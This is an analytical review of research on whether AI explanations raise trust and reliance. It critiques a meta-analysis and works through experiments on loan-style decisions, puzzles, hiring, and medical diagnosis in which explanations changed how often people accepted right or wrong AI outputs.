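A meta-analysis combines many studies into a single estimate and can reveal effects too small for most of them to detect. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. This is less than a third of 0.62 and corresponds to about 4% of shared variance.

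The studies' results differ a good deal. Atf and Lewis report an *I*² of 78%, so chance accounts for only about 22% of the variation between studies. The true correlations have a variance (*tau*²) of 0.009, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.095.

These figures give the range in which the true correlation of a new, similar study would probably fall. Because correlations can't exceed 1, statisticians first convert them to a scale without that limit, on which 0.196 becomes 0.199. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives 0.013 to 0.385, which converts back to about 0.01 to 0.37, or from almost no link to a moderate one. The paper's own interval, 0.174 to 0.210, is much narrower because it describes only the uncertainty in the average.

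The paper contains several inconsistencies:

- The abstract calls the correlation moderate, while the results section calls it weak. By the cutoffs that the paper cites, anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.
- The average is 0.196 in a table and 0.194 in the text.
- The *Z* statistic, which tests whether the average differs from zero, is 17.126 in the table and 7.68 in the text.
- The paper counts 30 qualitative studies, although its own rules exclude them.

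The first two hardly matter. An *I*² of 78% and a *tau*² of 0.009 across 90 studies imply a *Z* statistic between 17 and 18, so the table looks right and the text wrong. Either value would be highly significant.

The qualitative studies are a more serious problem. Interview studies, for example, don't normally produce a correlation, so it is unclear what they could have contributed to the average. Yet the calculation does seem to have used all 90 studies, because *Z* would be about 14 if 30 of them had contributed nothing. The average of 0.196 is best treated as a rough estimate.

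Even a perfect meta-analysis might not contradict the surveys. The five survey correlations between trust and ratings of transparency, explainability or understanding ran from 0.38 to 0.63, all above the range expected for a study like those Atf and Lewis combined. This suggests that the two sets of figures measure different things. The surveys correlate two opinions held by the same person, while many experiments compare people who received an explanation with people who didn't. A meta-analysis can convert the difference in trust between those groups into a correlation.

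For two groups of equal size, a difference of *d* standard deviations converts to a correlation of *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4). A correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect for an explanation. A correlation of 0.62 would require a difference of 1.58 standard deviations, about twice the difference in trust between the basic and everything groups in the "Trust Junk" experiment.

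A correlation of 0.62 between perceived transparency and trust and one of about 0.20 between explanations and trust could even describe the same system. Suppose the first correlation arises entirely because perceived transparency increases trust. An explanation that raised perceived transparency by 0.65 of a standard deviation would then raise trust by 0.62 × 0.65, or 0.40 of a standard deviation. In an experiment that compared people with and without the explanation, that difference would correspond to a correlation of about 0.20.

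## Whether reported trust predicts what people do

Studies that measure both trust and reliance usually find a weak link between them, and sometimes one changes while the other doesn't. This matters because both the benefits of trust and the harm from over-trust come through reliance. For example, explanations may raise a loan officer's trust rating a little, but the bank's lending changes only if the officer also decides some applications differently.

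### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the system's output. The *switch rate* excludes cases where people already agreed with the system. Researchers ask people for a decision before showing them the output, then count how often they adopt the output when it differs from their own answer.

Suppose two loan officers each make initial decisions on 20 applications, see the software's recommendations, and then make their final decisions. Neither officer changes a decision that matches the software's recommendation.

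| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that matched the software | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Other decisions changed to match it | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch rate | 33% | 67% |

The two officers have the same agreement rate, but the second gave up their own view twice as often as the first. Trust ratings can have the same problem as agreement rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

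For amounts, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an officer would lend $10,000, the software advises $20,000, and the officer settles on $14,000, the weight is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. However, different habits can produce the same average. An officer who always moves 40% of the way toward the advice has an average weight of 0.4, and so does one who fully adopts four recommendations in ten and ignores the rest.

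### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's answer

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and reliance. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each person saw the grades, family background and payment records of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system gave a prediction for every student and was right about 11 of them. Participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right.

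About half of the participants saw the prediction immediately. The others decided first, then saw the prediction and could change their minds. In each group, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction, so the explanations gave supporting reasons even when the prediction was wrong.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust on a five-point questionnaire, and the average was 3.22. They had agreed with 73% of the predictions, and those who decided first had switched in 35% of the cases where they and the system disagreed. Trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it shared about 6% of its variance with each. A person whose trust was one standard deviation above average would be expected to agree with the system in only about half a case more out of 15.

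The explanations affected trust differently depending on when people saw the prediction.

| Average trust | Saw the prediction immediately | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the system or accepted its wrong predictions. Even if the correlation of 0.25 between trust and agreement were entirely causal, the rise in trust from 3.20 to 3.34 would increase agreement by less than one percentage point.

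Deciding first had no overall effect on trust, but it raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%, judging by the published coefficient. This was surprising because some earlier research had found that deciding first reduced over-reliance. Participants who thought they knew the subject well reported more trust, but they did not rely on the system more.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct, which seems right, but the correlation of 0.25 may make them look less related than they are. Fifteen cases give only a rough measure of someone's tendency to rely on a system. If everyone had the same 73% chance of accepting each prediction, chance alone would give their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 12.5. Chance would contribute somewhat less if some predictions were much easier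 to accept than others, but it probably still caused a good deal of the variation between participants, which no questionnaire could predict. The participants also had nothing at stake, so some may not have thought hard about either the students or the questionnaire.

A fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a higher correlation between trust and following the AI's advice, 0.425 overall, but this result is difficult to interpret. The correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none. This can happen if the groups with higher average trust also followed more advice. But if these three groups made up the whole sample, the differences between them would have to account for roughly half of the variation in both measures, which is a lot for a change in explanations.

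A participant's comment suggests one reason less trusting people might agree with a system more often: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the advice is usually right, people who check it will often agree with it.

Whether trust predicts behavior may also depend on the kind of trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI system, and only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance (standardized coefficient of 0.21).

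### Leaving the decision to the system

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) tested demonstrated trust by hiding the AI's answers, much as Miller recommends. Its 360 participants classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. They practiced on five mushrooms with charts showing how much each feature counted toward the model's prediction. Half could change the features and see how the prediction changed, while the others saw fixed charts.

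Participants then saw 20 new mushrooms without charts or predictions. They could classify each one themselves or leave it to the model, and they found out immediately whether the answer was right. They earned 15 points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one, 25 in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. The points affected their pay.

Participants left only 35% of the decisions to the model, and neither the size of the penalty nor the type of chart made a significant difference. They earned fewer points as a result, because they were wrong about 45% of the mushrooms they classified themselves, while the model was wrong about 20% of those it was given. If these error rates were the same in both groups, leaving a mushroom to the model earned about 7 points on average in the high-risk group, and classifying it oneself lost about 3. In the low-risk group, leaving it to the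 model earned about 10 points on average, and classifying it oneself earned about 4.

By the end, most participants said they tended to trust the model, although they had mostly avoided using it. How often a person delegated to the model accounted for only about 1% of the variance in final trust ratings. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues suggest that trust grew because people noticed how few mistakes the model made.

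That explanation also makes the gap less puzzling, because participants gave the final rating after all 20 decisions, and it may reflect what they had learned too late to use. With another 20 mushrooms, they might have delegated more. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made people more willing to delegate.

### Advice from a source people say they don't want

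Low trust doesn't necessarily protect people from influence. *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The more than 1,250 participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or from AI, and most chose a human.

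Participants then made investments that could win or lose them real money. They chose an amount, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then revise the amount. The AI's advice changed their decisions about as much as the human advice did. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less preferred a human adviser more strongly, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

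An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, gives more detail on two experiments with 138 and 578 people, apparently the first two of the three. In the first, participants made 32 investments each. Their average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning that on average they moved a little less than halfway toward the recommendation.

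The poster also shows that people who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers gave more weight to advice from the kind they preferred. But their stated intention to take the advice better predicted what they did. This makes sense, because someone can prefer human advisers in general and still find a particular AI recommendation useful.

These experiments show that people can say they distrust AI and still follow its advice. They did not test whether explaining the recommendations would have changed people's trust or investments. They also did not assess whether the advice was any good, so following it was not necessarily a mistake.

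*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a gap between preferences and behavior. In three experiments with 1,176 people and real rewards, participants followed recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. The chatbot also gave reasons for its recommendations far more often than the human advisers did.

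But average donations did not differ significantly. People gave £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice. This is probably because the advice was so similar. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's average was £36.70 and the human average was £35.90. Trusting one adviser more would do little to change a decision if the other would have recommended the same thing.

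### An early test with explanations

Kartikeya (2021), in *Examining Correlation Between Trust and Transparency with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that explanations and higher trust ratings do not always go together. Participants read 15 restaurant reviews and guessed how many stars each reviewer had given. They then saw a model's guess and could revise their own. One group of 25 saw only the model's guess. Another 25 also saw a LIME chart showing the words that most influenced the guess and the model's confidence in each possible rating.

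Kartikeya counted people as influenced if their second guess was closer to the model's than their first guess was, and left out cases where the first guess already matched the model's. For example, someone who guessed two stars, saw that the model guessed four, and changed to three counted as influenced. On this measure, explanations increased the model's influence whether or not its guess was right.

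| The model's guess | Influenced without explanations | Influenced with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 60% |
| Slightly wrong | 33% | 56% |
| Totally wrong | 50% | 65% |

Participants followed the model more when they saw explanations, including when it was badly wrong, but their reported trust did not differ significantly. On the trust scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, they averaged 4.71 out of 7 without explanations and 4.50 with them. A company that relied on this questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the explanations had no effect.

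The experiment was small, and only three of the 15 guesses were totally wrong. The charts also combined an explanation with confidence scores, so either could have increased the model's influence. The measure treats a one-star change the same as a four-star change. People may have been more open to influence when the model was totally wrong partly because its guess was often far from theirs, and even a small move toward it counted.

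### Whether trust scales predict adoption

Supporters of trust questionnaires can reply that these are useful because they predict whether people will adopt a system and keep using it, so a single decision is the wrong test. For example, a loan officer who distrusts the software may follow today's recommendation and still vote against renewing the license.

Some evidence supports the first part of this reply. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-item trust scale developed by McGrath and colleagues predicted people's intention to rely on AI. Rehman found a correlation of 0.42 between trust and self-reported reliance. In the investment experiments, people with less trust in AI were more likely to want a human adviser, so trust may affect which source people consult even if it has little effect on how they use the advice.

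However, intentions and self-reported reliance are also measured by questionnaire, so common-method bias can inflate their correlation with trust. People may even use systems they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but relied on it heavily, partly because asking it was socially easier than asking a human expert. People may also avoid systems for reasons that have little to do with output quality. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports that 42% of people in a UK study deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns.

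The evidence on long-term use is much weaker. None of the experiments above followed people for months, and reliance can change within a single session. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had been consistently right and 21% of the time if it had been consistently wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

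A trust rating from someone's first week with a system could quickly become outdated if they learn how often the system is right. To test whether trust scales predict lasting use, researchers would need to measure people's trust at the start and compare it with logs of what they did over the following months.

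## Whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

In some experiments, people accept more of an AI system's wrong answers when the answers come with explanations. In others they accept fewer, or the explanations make no measurable difference. Much of this variation probably comes from differences between tasks and kinds of explanation, but some of it comes from weak tests.

### What a fair test needs

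A bank could test whether explanations make its loan officers accept wrong recommendations from its software. It would collect old applications whose outcomes it knows, including many that the software got wrong. Half of the officers would see only the software's recommendations on these applications. The other half would see the same recommendations with the explanations the software actually produces. The bank would then count separately how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted.

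If the groups saw different applications, one group's wrong recommendations might be easier to spot. A single score for correct decisions could also mislead the bank, because accepting more right answers can hide the harm of accepting more wrong ones, as in the invented example of 100 cases. Trust ratings can't replace counts of acceptances because they predict behavior only weakly. The added material also has to explain the recommendations. In the "Trust Junk" experiment, people followed more wrong predictions when they saw more information, but that information didn't explain the predictions.

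The bank would also need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 50% to 60%. If the software is right 80% of the time and each officer reviews 20 applications, the bank would need nearly 100 officers per group. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

### Explanations against probabilities

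*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scored right and wrong answers separately in two tasks. One used RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The other used four-option logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

In the main puzzle experiment, 100 people each tried ten hard puzzles. Twenty of them worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI model's answer. One of these groups saw only the answer, while the other three also saw either a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most, or the model's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right about six and wrong about four. The LSAT experiment used the same mix with 80 people, and one of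 its four groups read explanations written by human experts.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
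| LSAT | Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The 57.0% figure is calculated from the two columns before it. *Correcting* a wrong answer means rejecting it and then choosing the right one.

People corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong puzzle answers (about 13 of 80) when they read a fluent explanation, compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) when they saw probabilities. There are several reasons not to attribute the whole gap to the explanations.

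The explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, while the probability group saw answers from a neural network called DCNet. The models make different mistakes, so the researchers had to choose a separate set of puzzles for each. Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting than DCNet's, or may have been on harder puzzles.

Probabilities could also have helped people correct mistakes for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Someone who sees 34% for one option and 31% for another knows which alternative to consider next. This would help in a task where people working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Many people who rejected a wrong answer probably replaced it with another wrong one, so the explanation group accepted at most 83.8% of the wrong answers, and perhaps considerably fewer.

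Chance could also account for some of the gap. Cohen and colleagues compared correction across all four groups that saw an AI answer and report *p* = .055. If the kind of help made no difference, differences at least this large would occur about one time in 18, slightly more often than the usual cutoff of one in 20. The two percentages are also the lowest and highest of the four, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate the true difference.

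A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. Its 27 participants answered each of up to 16 puzzles three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing a written explanation or a heatmap. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
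| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. The effect of the explanation did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference. People who had already settled on an answer may also have been reluctant to change it a minute later.

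### What the revision changed

*The Persuasion Paradox*, the first version of the paper (April 2026), concluded from the puzzle results that written explanations did worse than probabilities, and argued that people struggle to turn sentences back into shapes. The revised version, which has a new title, calls these differences descriptive. It reports that no form of extra help made people significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone did.

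The revision also puts less emphasis on *selective automation*, a policy that accepts the AI's answer if its top probability is more than ten percentage points above the next one, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The policy would have scored 69.5% on the puzzles, but the researchers calculated this from the answers of the 20 people in the probability group and did not test it separately. Its advantage comes entirely from accepting more of the AI's right answers (95.0%), since it corrects slightly fewer of the wrong ones than people did (31.2%).

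The finding that confidence rose without a rise in accuracy still holds, as does the LSAT result, which points the other way. All the LSAT answers came from one model, ChatGPT-5, so the groups are easier to compare. People who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than people who saw only the answers. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

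The gain in accuracy is clearly significant, but the gain in correction is less certain. The paper reports the same test result (*H* = 22.30) for both, and one is probably a copying error. A rough calculation from the published percentages, which treats every answer as independent, gives *p* ≈ .07 for the differences in correction.

The content of the LSAT explanations may have helped. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, including those it rejected, so readers could check each one against the question. An explanation that only supports the chosen answer gives readers much less information for judging the others.

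### A chart that should have exposed the error

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, kept the system's outputs the same and varied only the explanation. In their online experiment, 218 people, about 40% of whom had recruiting experience, judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each participant read the applicants' CVs, saw an algorithm's estimate of how suitable each applicant was, and then gave their own rating from 0 to 100.

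The algorithm's score for three applicants matched a benchmark based on earlier ratings by six graduate students. Its score for the other three was 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English affected the score.

The researchers designed the charts to reveal the errors. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both counting against the applicant. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong. The researchers expected the charts to make people more surprised by the low scores and therefore reject them.

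Participants noticed the errors to some extent. Their ratings differed from the algorithm's score by about 27 points when it was wrong and 15 when it was right. But the charts didn't make the wrong scores seem more surprising, and people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to those scores. The published correlations imply a difference of about 3 points on the 100-point scale. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference.

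This is fairly good evidence that an explanation can increase the influence of a wrong output, even when the explanation contains the clue to the mistake. The effect was small compared with the 27 points by which people departed from the wrong scores, and it came from an exploratory analysis after the planned one had found nothing. The paper gives the key result as *p* < .001, but its *F* statistic of 7.40 corresponds to about .007, which is still significant.

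The charts affected participants' responses only when the scores were wrong. A persuasive explanation should also make people follow accurate scores more closely, but only if they would otherwise have disagreed with them. The accurate scores were already fairly close to what participants thought, so the charts had less room to change their responses.

The charts also made participants feel they understood the algorithm better, with ratings rising from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5, but did not increase their trust in it. In Kartikeya's experiment with restaurant reviews, explanations similarly increased a model's influence without raising reported trust.

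### Misleading explanations in medicine

The charts in the hiring experiment were wrong in the same direction as the scores. An explanation can also be accurate while the answer is wrong. The bank's software might correctly report two late payments but wrongly predict that the applicant will default. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of medical imaging, separately varied whether the AI's advice and its explanations were correct. Explanations helped when both were right or both were wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, people were more likely to agree with the advice.

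Better explanations may not stop people from accepting wrong answers. A radiologist who finds that a system has described a scan accurately has some reason to believe its diagnosis. If the system describes scans well but diagnoses them badly, checking its descriptions will make the radiologist more confident in its wrong diagnoses.

Medical students seem particularly vulnerable to wrong explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 of them. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. The students who read misleading explanations were also no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they could not rely on their own doubts to tell when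 they needed help.

The trial shows that misleading explanations can do harm, but not how often they would in practice. If one in a hundred of a system's explanations were misleading, the harm could be small even if every student believed the misleading ones. A misleading explanation also suggests a particular wrong diagnosis, so some of the harm may come from that suggestion rather than from the reasons given for it.

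A larger study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested non-experts and primary care clinicians. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts became more accurate with AI, but largely because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in the same way, but HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation.

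### Explanations that admit a weakness

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied answers from retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and write a short answer from what they find. The participants were 21 crowd workers. For each of 30 questions, participants saw a good answer based on relevant documents and a worse one that covered only part of the topic or came from the language model's memory without any documents. They chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

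Each explanation was a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note on whether the answer covered the topic fully. Participants trusted the better answer more than the worse one in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from preferring the worse answer to the better one. Links from statements to sources produced the most switches (27) and notes on coverage the fewest (19).

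This is a big improvement, but the explanations differed from those in most other experiments. All of them were truthful, and those attached to the worse answers stated what was wrong, for example that the answer had no traceable origin. These were closer to warnings than to reasons for believing an answer. A loan officer would presumably also be more careful if the software displayed a warning that there was no evidence for its recommendation.

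The participants had just judged each pair without explanations, so they may have guessed that the new information was supposed to change their minds. Six workers also supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so there were fewer participants than comparisons. And the worse answers were not necessarily false, because a language model can state a fact correctly without being able to cite a source for it.

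The explanations had less influence when participants cared about something else. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some thought sources were irrelevant to questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Even with explanations, participants did not favor the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* tested explanations on eight professionals doing their normal work of scoring sleep recordings. Each marked brief arousals in about twelve hours of recordings, working without AI, with an AI system that showed only its detections, and with a version that also explained them. They used the AI either from the start or to check their own scoring after they had finished. When they used it as a check, adding explanations improved the median score for detecting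 arousals by about 30% over showing detections alone.

This kind of score falls both when a professional accepts a false detection and when they miss a real arousal, so the improvement doesn't show which mistake became rarer. This matters because the researchers had set the system to avoid missing arousals, which produced more false alarms, so the professionals' main job was to reject wrong detections. But the explanations of individual detections showed only the signals that counted in favor of an arousal, which could make false alarms look better founded than they were.

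The researchers saw signs of misplaced trust, but with only eight professionals they could hardly estimate how common it was. The reference scores are also a limitation, because the researchers measured the 30% improvement against the same clinical standard they used to train the AI, which favors people who follow the system closely. Seven of the eight professionals said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

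### When rejecting right answers costs more

People can also misuse an AI system by rejecting its correct answers. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians lost more accuracy this way than by accepting wrong advice. Each of the 125 participants checked the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

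The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were less specialized doctors or trainees, and that the AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice.

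Most of that gain could come from the AI's prediction, since the comparison is with no AI at all. But Gaube and colleagues also report that annotations led participants to reject correct advice less often and perform better, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about answers that are easy to check. An annotation shows a doctor where to look, and the doctor can then see whether there is blood.

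Rejecting correct advice did more harm partly because the AI was usually right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a participant who rejects a quarter of the correct ones makes 10 mistakes, as many as one who accepts every wrong prediction. Participants would therefore have to accept wrong predictions at four times the rate they reject correct ones for over-reliance to cause as many mistakes. If the AI were right about only half of the scans, equal rates would cause equal numbers of mistakes.

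The result doesn't conflict with experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of safety here, because a missed bleed can do more harm than a false alarm, yet both count as one wrong diagnosis.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks, where people choose among fixed options and each choice is right or wrong. People who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who saw the predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), in a comparison that included 7,706 participants.

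A difference of 0.09 is very small. A randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. The true effect may be smaller still, because studies whose methods left more room for bias tended to report larger benefits.

| Risk of bias in the study | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
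| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature-importance explanations, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant.

It might seem to follow that explanations do little harm, since on average they don't make people less accurate. But Haag did not separate right outputs from wrong ones, and large changes in acceptance can cancel out. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and people who reject its answer are right in a share *c*, whether or not the AI was right. If explanations raise acceptance of right answers by *a* and of wrong answers by *b*, then:

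change in accuracy = *p* × *a* × (1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*) × *b* × *c*

If an AI is right 80% of the time and people are right half the time, a rise of 5 percentage points in accepting the AI's right answers offsets a rise of 20 points in accepting its wrong ones. An average effect on accuracy close to zero could therefore mean that explanations persuade people, that they do nothing, or that some help and others harm.

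Some studies suggest that explanations often change behavior very little. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues on predicting student dropout, explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations on clinicians who estimated the age of a pregnancy from images. The explanations raised their confidence but had no significant effect on their trust or reliance.

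The table below compares the results. Where a study did not score right and wrong outputs separately, it gives the combined result.

| Source | Task | Who was tested | Effect on right outputs | Effect on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Visual puzzles, explanation against probabilities | 100 people in five groups | Acceptance 84% against 76%, not significant | Correction 16% against 38%, *p* = .055 across four groups |
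| Cohen and colleagues | LSAT questions, explanation against answer alone | 80 people in four groups | Acceptance 89% against 63% | Correction 48% against 28%, significance uncertain |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Rating job applicants | 218 people, about 40% with recruiting experience | No significant effect | Ratings about 3 points closer to the wrong score |
| Teng and colleagues | Medical diagnosis | 111 medical students | No significant gain from correct explanations | Lower accuracy with misleading explanations |
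| MIT IMES | Skin diagnosis | Non-experts and primary care clinicians | Non-experts trusted the explanations | Non-experts trusted them as well; clinicians were not misled |
| Łajewska and Balog | Choosing between two answers | 21 crowd workers | Better answer preferred in 55% of comparisons, against 28% | 69 of 300 preferences moved from the worse answer to the better one |
| *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* | Marking arousals in sleep recordings | 8 professionals | Combined score about 30% better when AI served as a check | Part of the same score; signs of misplaced trust |
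| Gaube and colleagues | Finding bleeding on head CT scans | 50 radiologists and 75 less specialized doctors or trainees | Less rejection of correct advice | Accepting wrong advice cost less accuracy than rejecting correct advice |
| Haag | Classification tasks in 33 studies | 7,706 people | Combined gain of 0.09 standard deviations | Part of the same average |

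## What strengthens, weakens or reverses the link

An explanation that reassures one loan officer may confuse or irritate another. The correlation between explainability and trust varied considerably across the studies that Atf and Lewis combined. Researchers have looked for moderators that could account for such variation, but few of their findings have been tested again.

### How to test for a moderator

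Rehman tested whether AI literacy strengthens the link between explainability and understanding. The usual method is to add a product of two measures to a regression. With everything expressed in standard deviations from the average, the relevant part of Rehman's model is:

understanding = 0.349 × explainability + 0.078 × literacy + 0.192 × (explainability × literacy)

For someone of average literacy, the literacy score is 0, so the product is also 0 and the slope for explainability is 0.349. For someone one standard deviation above average, the slope is 0.349 + 0.192, or 0.541. The last column below shows each slope multiplied by 0.388, the path coefficient from understanding to trust.

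| AI literacy | Slope from explainability to understanding | Indirect effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | 0.156 | 0.061 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.135 |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | 0.541 | 0.210 |

In Rehman's model, AI literacy moderates only the link between transparency and understanding. Rehman assumed that extra understanding goes with the same amount of extra trust for everyone, and the model has no direct path from transparency to trust. The result therefore doesn't show that transparency and trust are more closely correlated among people who know more about AI.

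The moderation is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the product term runs from 0.119 to 0.268. But Rehman measured literacy with three self-ratings, one of them about confidence in using AI tools. People with low scores may have answered the whole questionnaire less carefully, which would also flatten their slope. Participants rated their own understanding too, so knowledgeable users may just feel surer that they have followed an explanation. This is one survey, and only an experiment could show whether teaching people about AI would help them use explanations.

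Moderators are also hard to detect in experiments. A simple comparison needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. If explanations raised trust by 0.6 standard deviations among experts and 0.2 among novices, detecting that difference of 0.4 would take about 800 people, half of them experts. None of the experiments described below had that many.

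### Clinicians and expertise

Many of the studies of professionals concern clinicians. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation.

Some of the evidence that explanations increase trust was weak. In one of the five studies, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had raised their trust, but this was their own impression, not a comparison of trust with and without explanations. One of the three studies that found no effect involved only two physicians.

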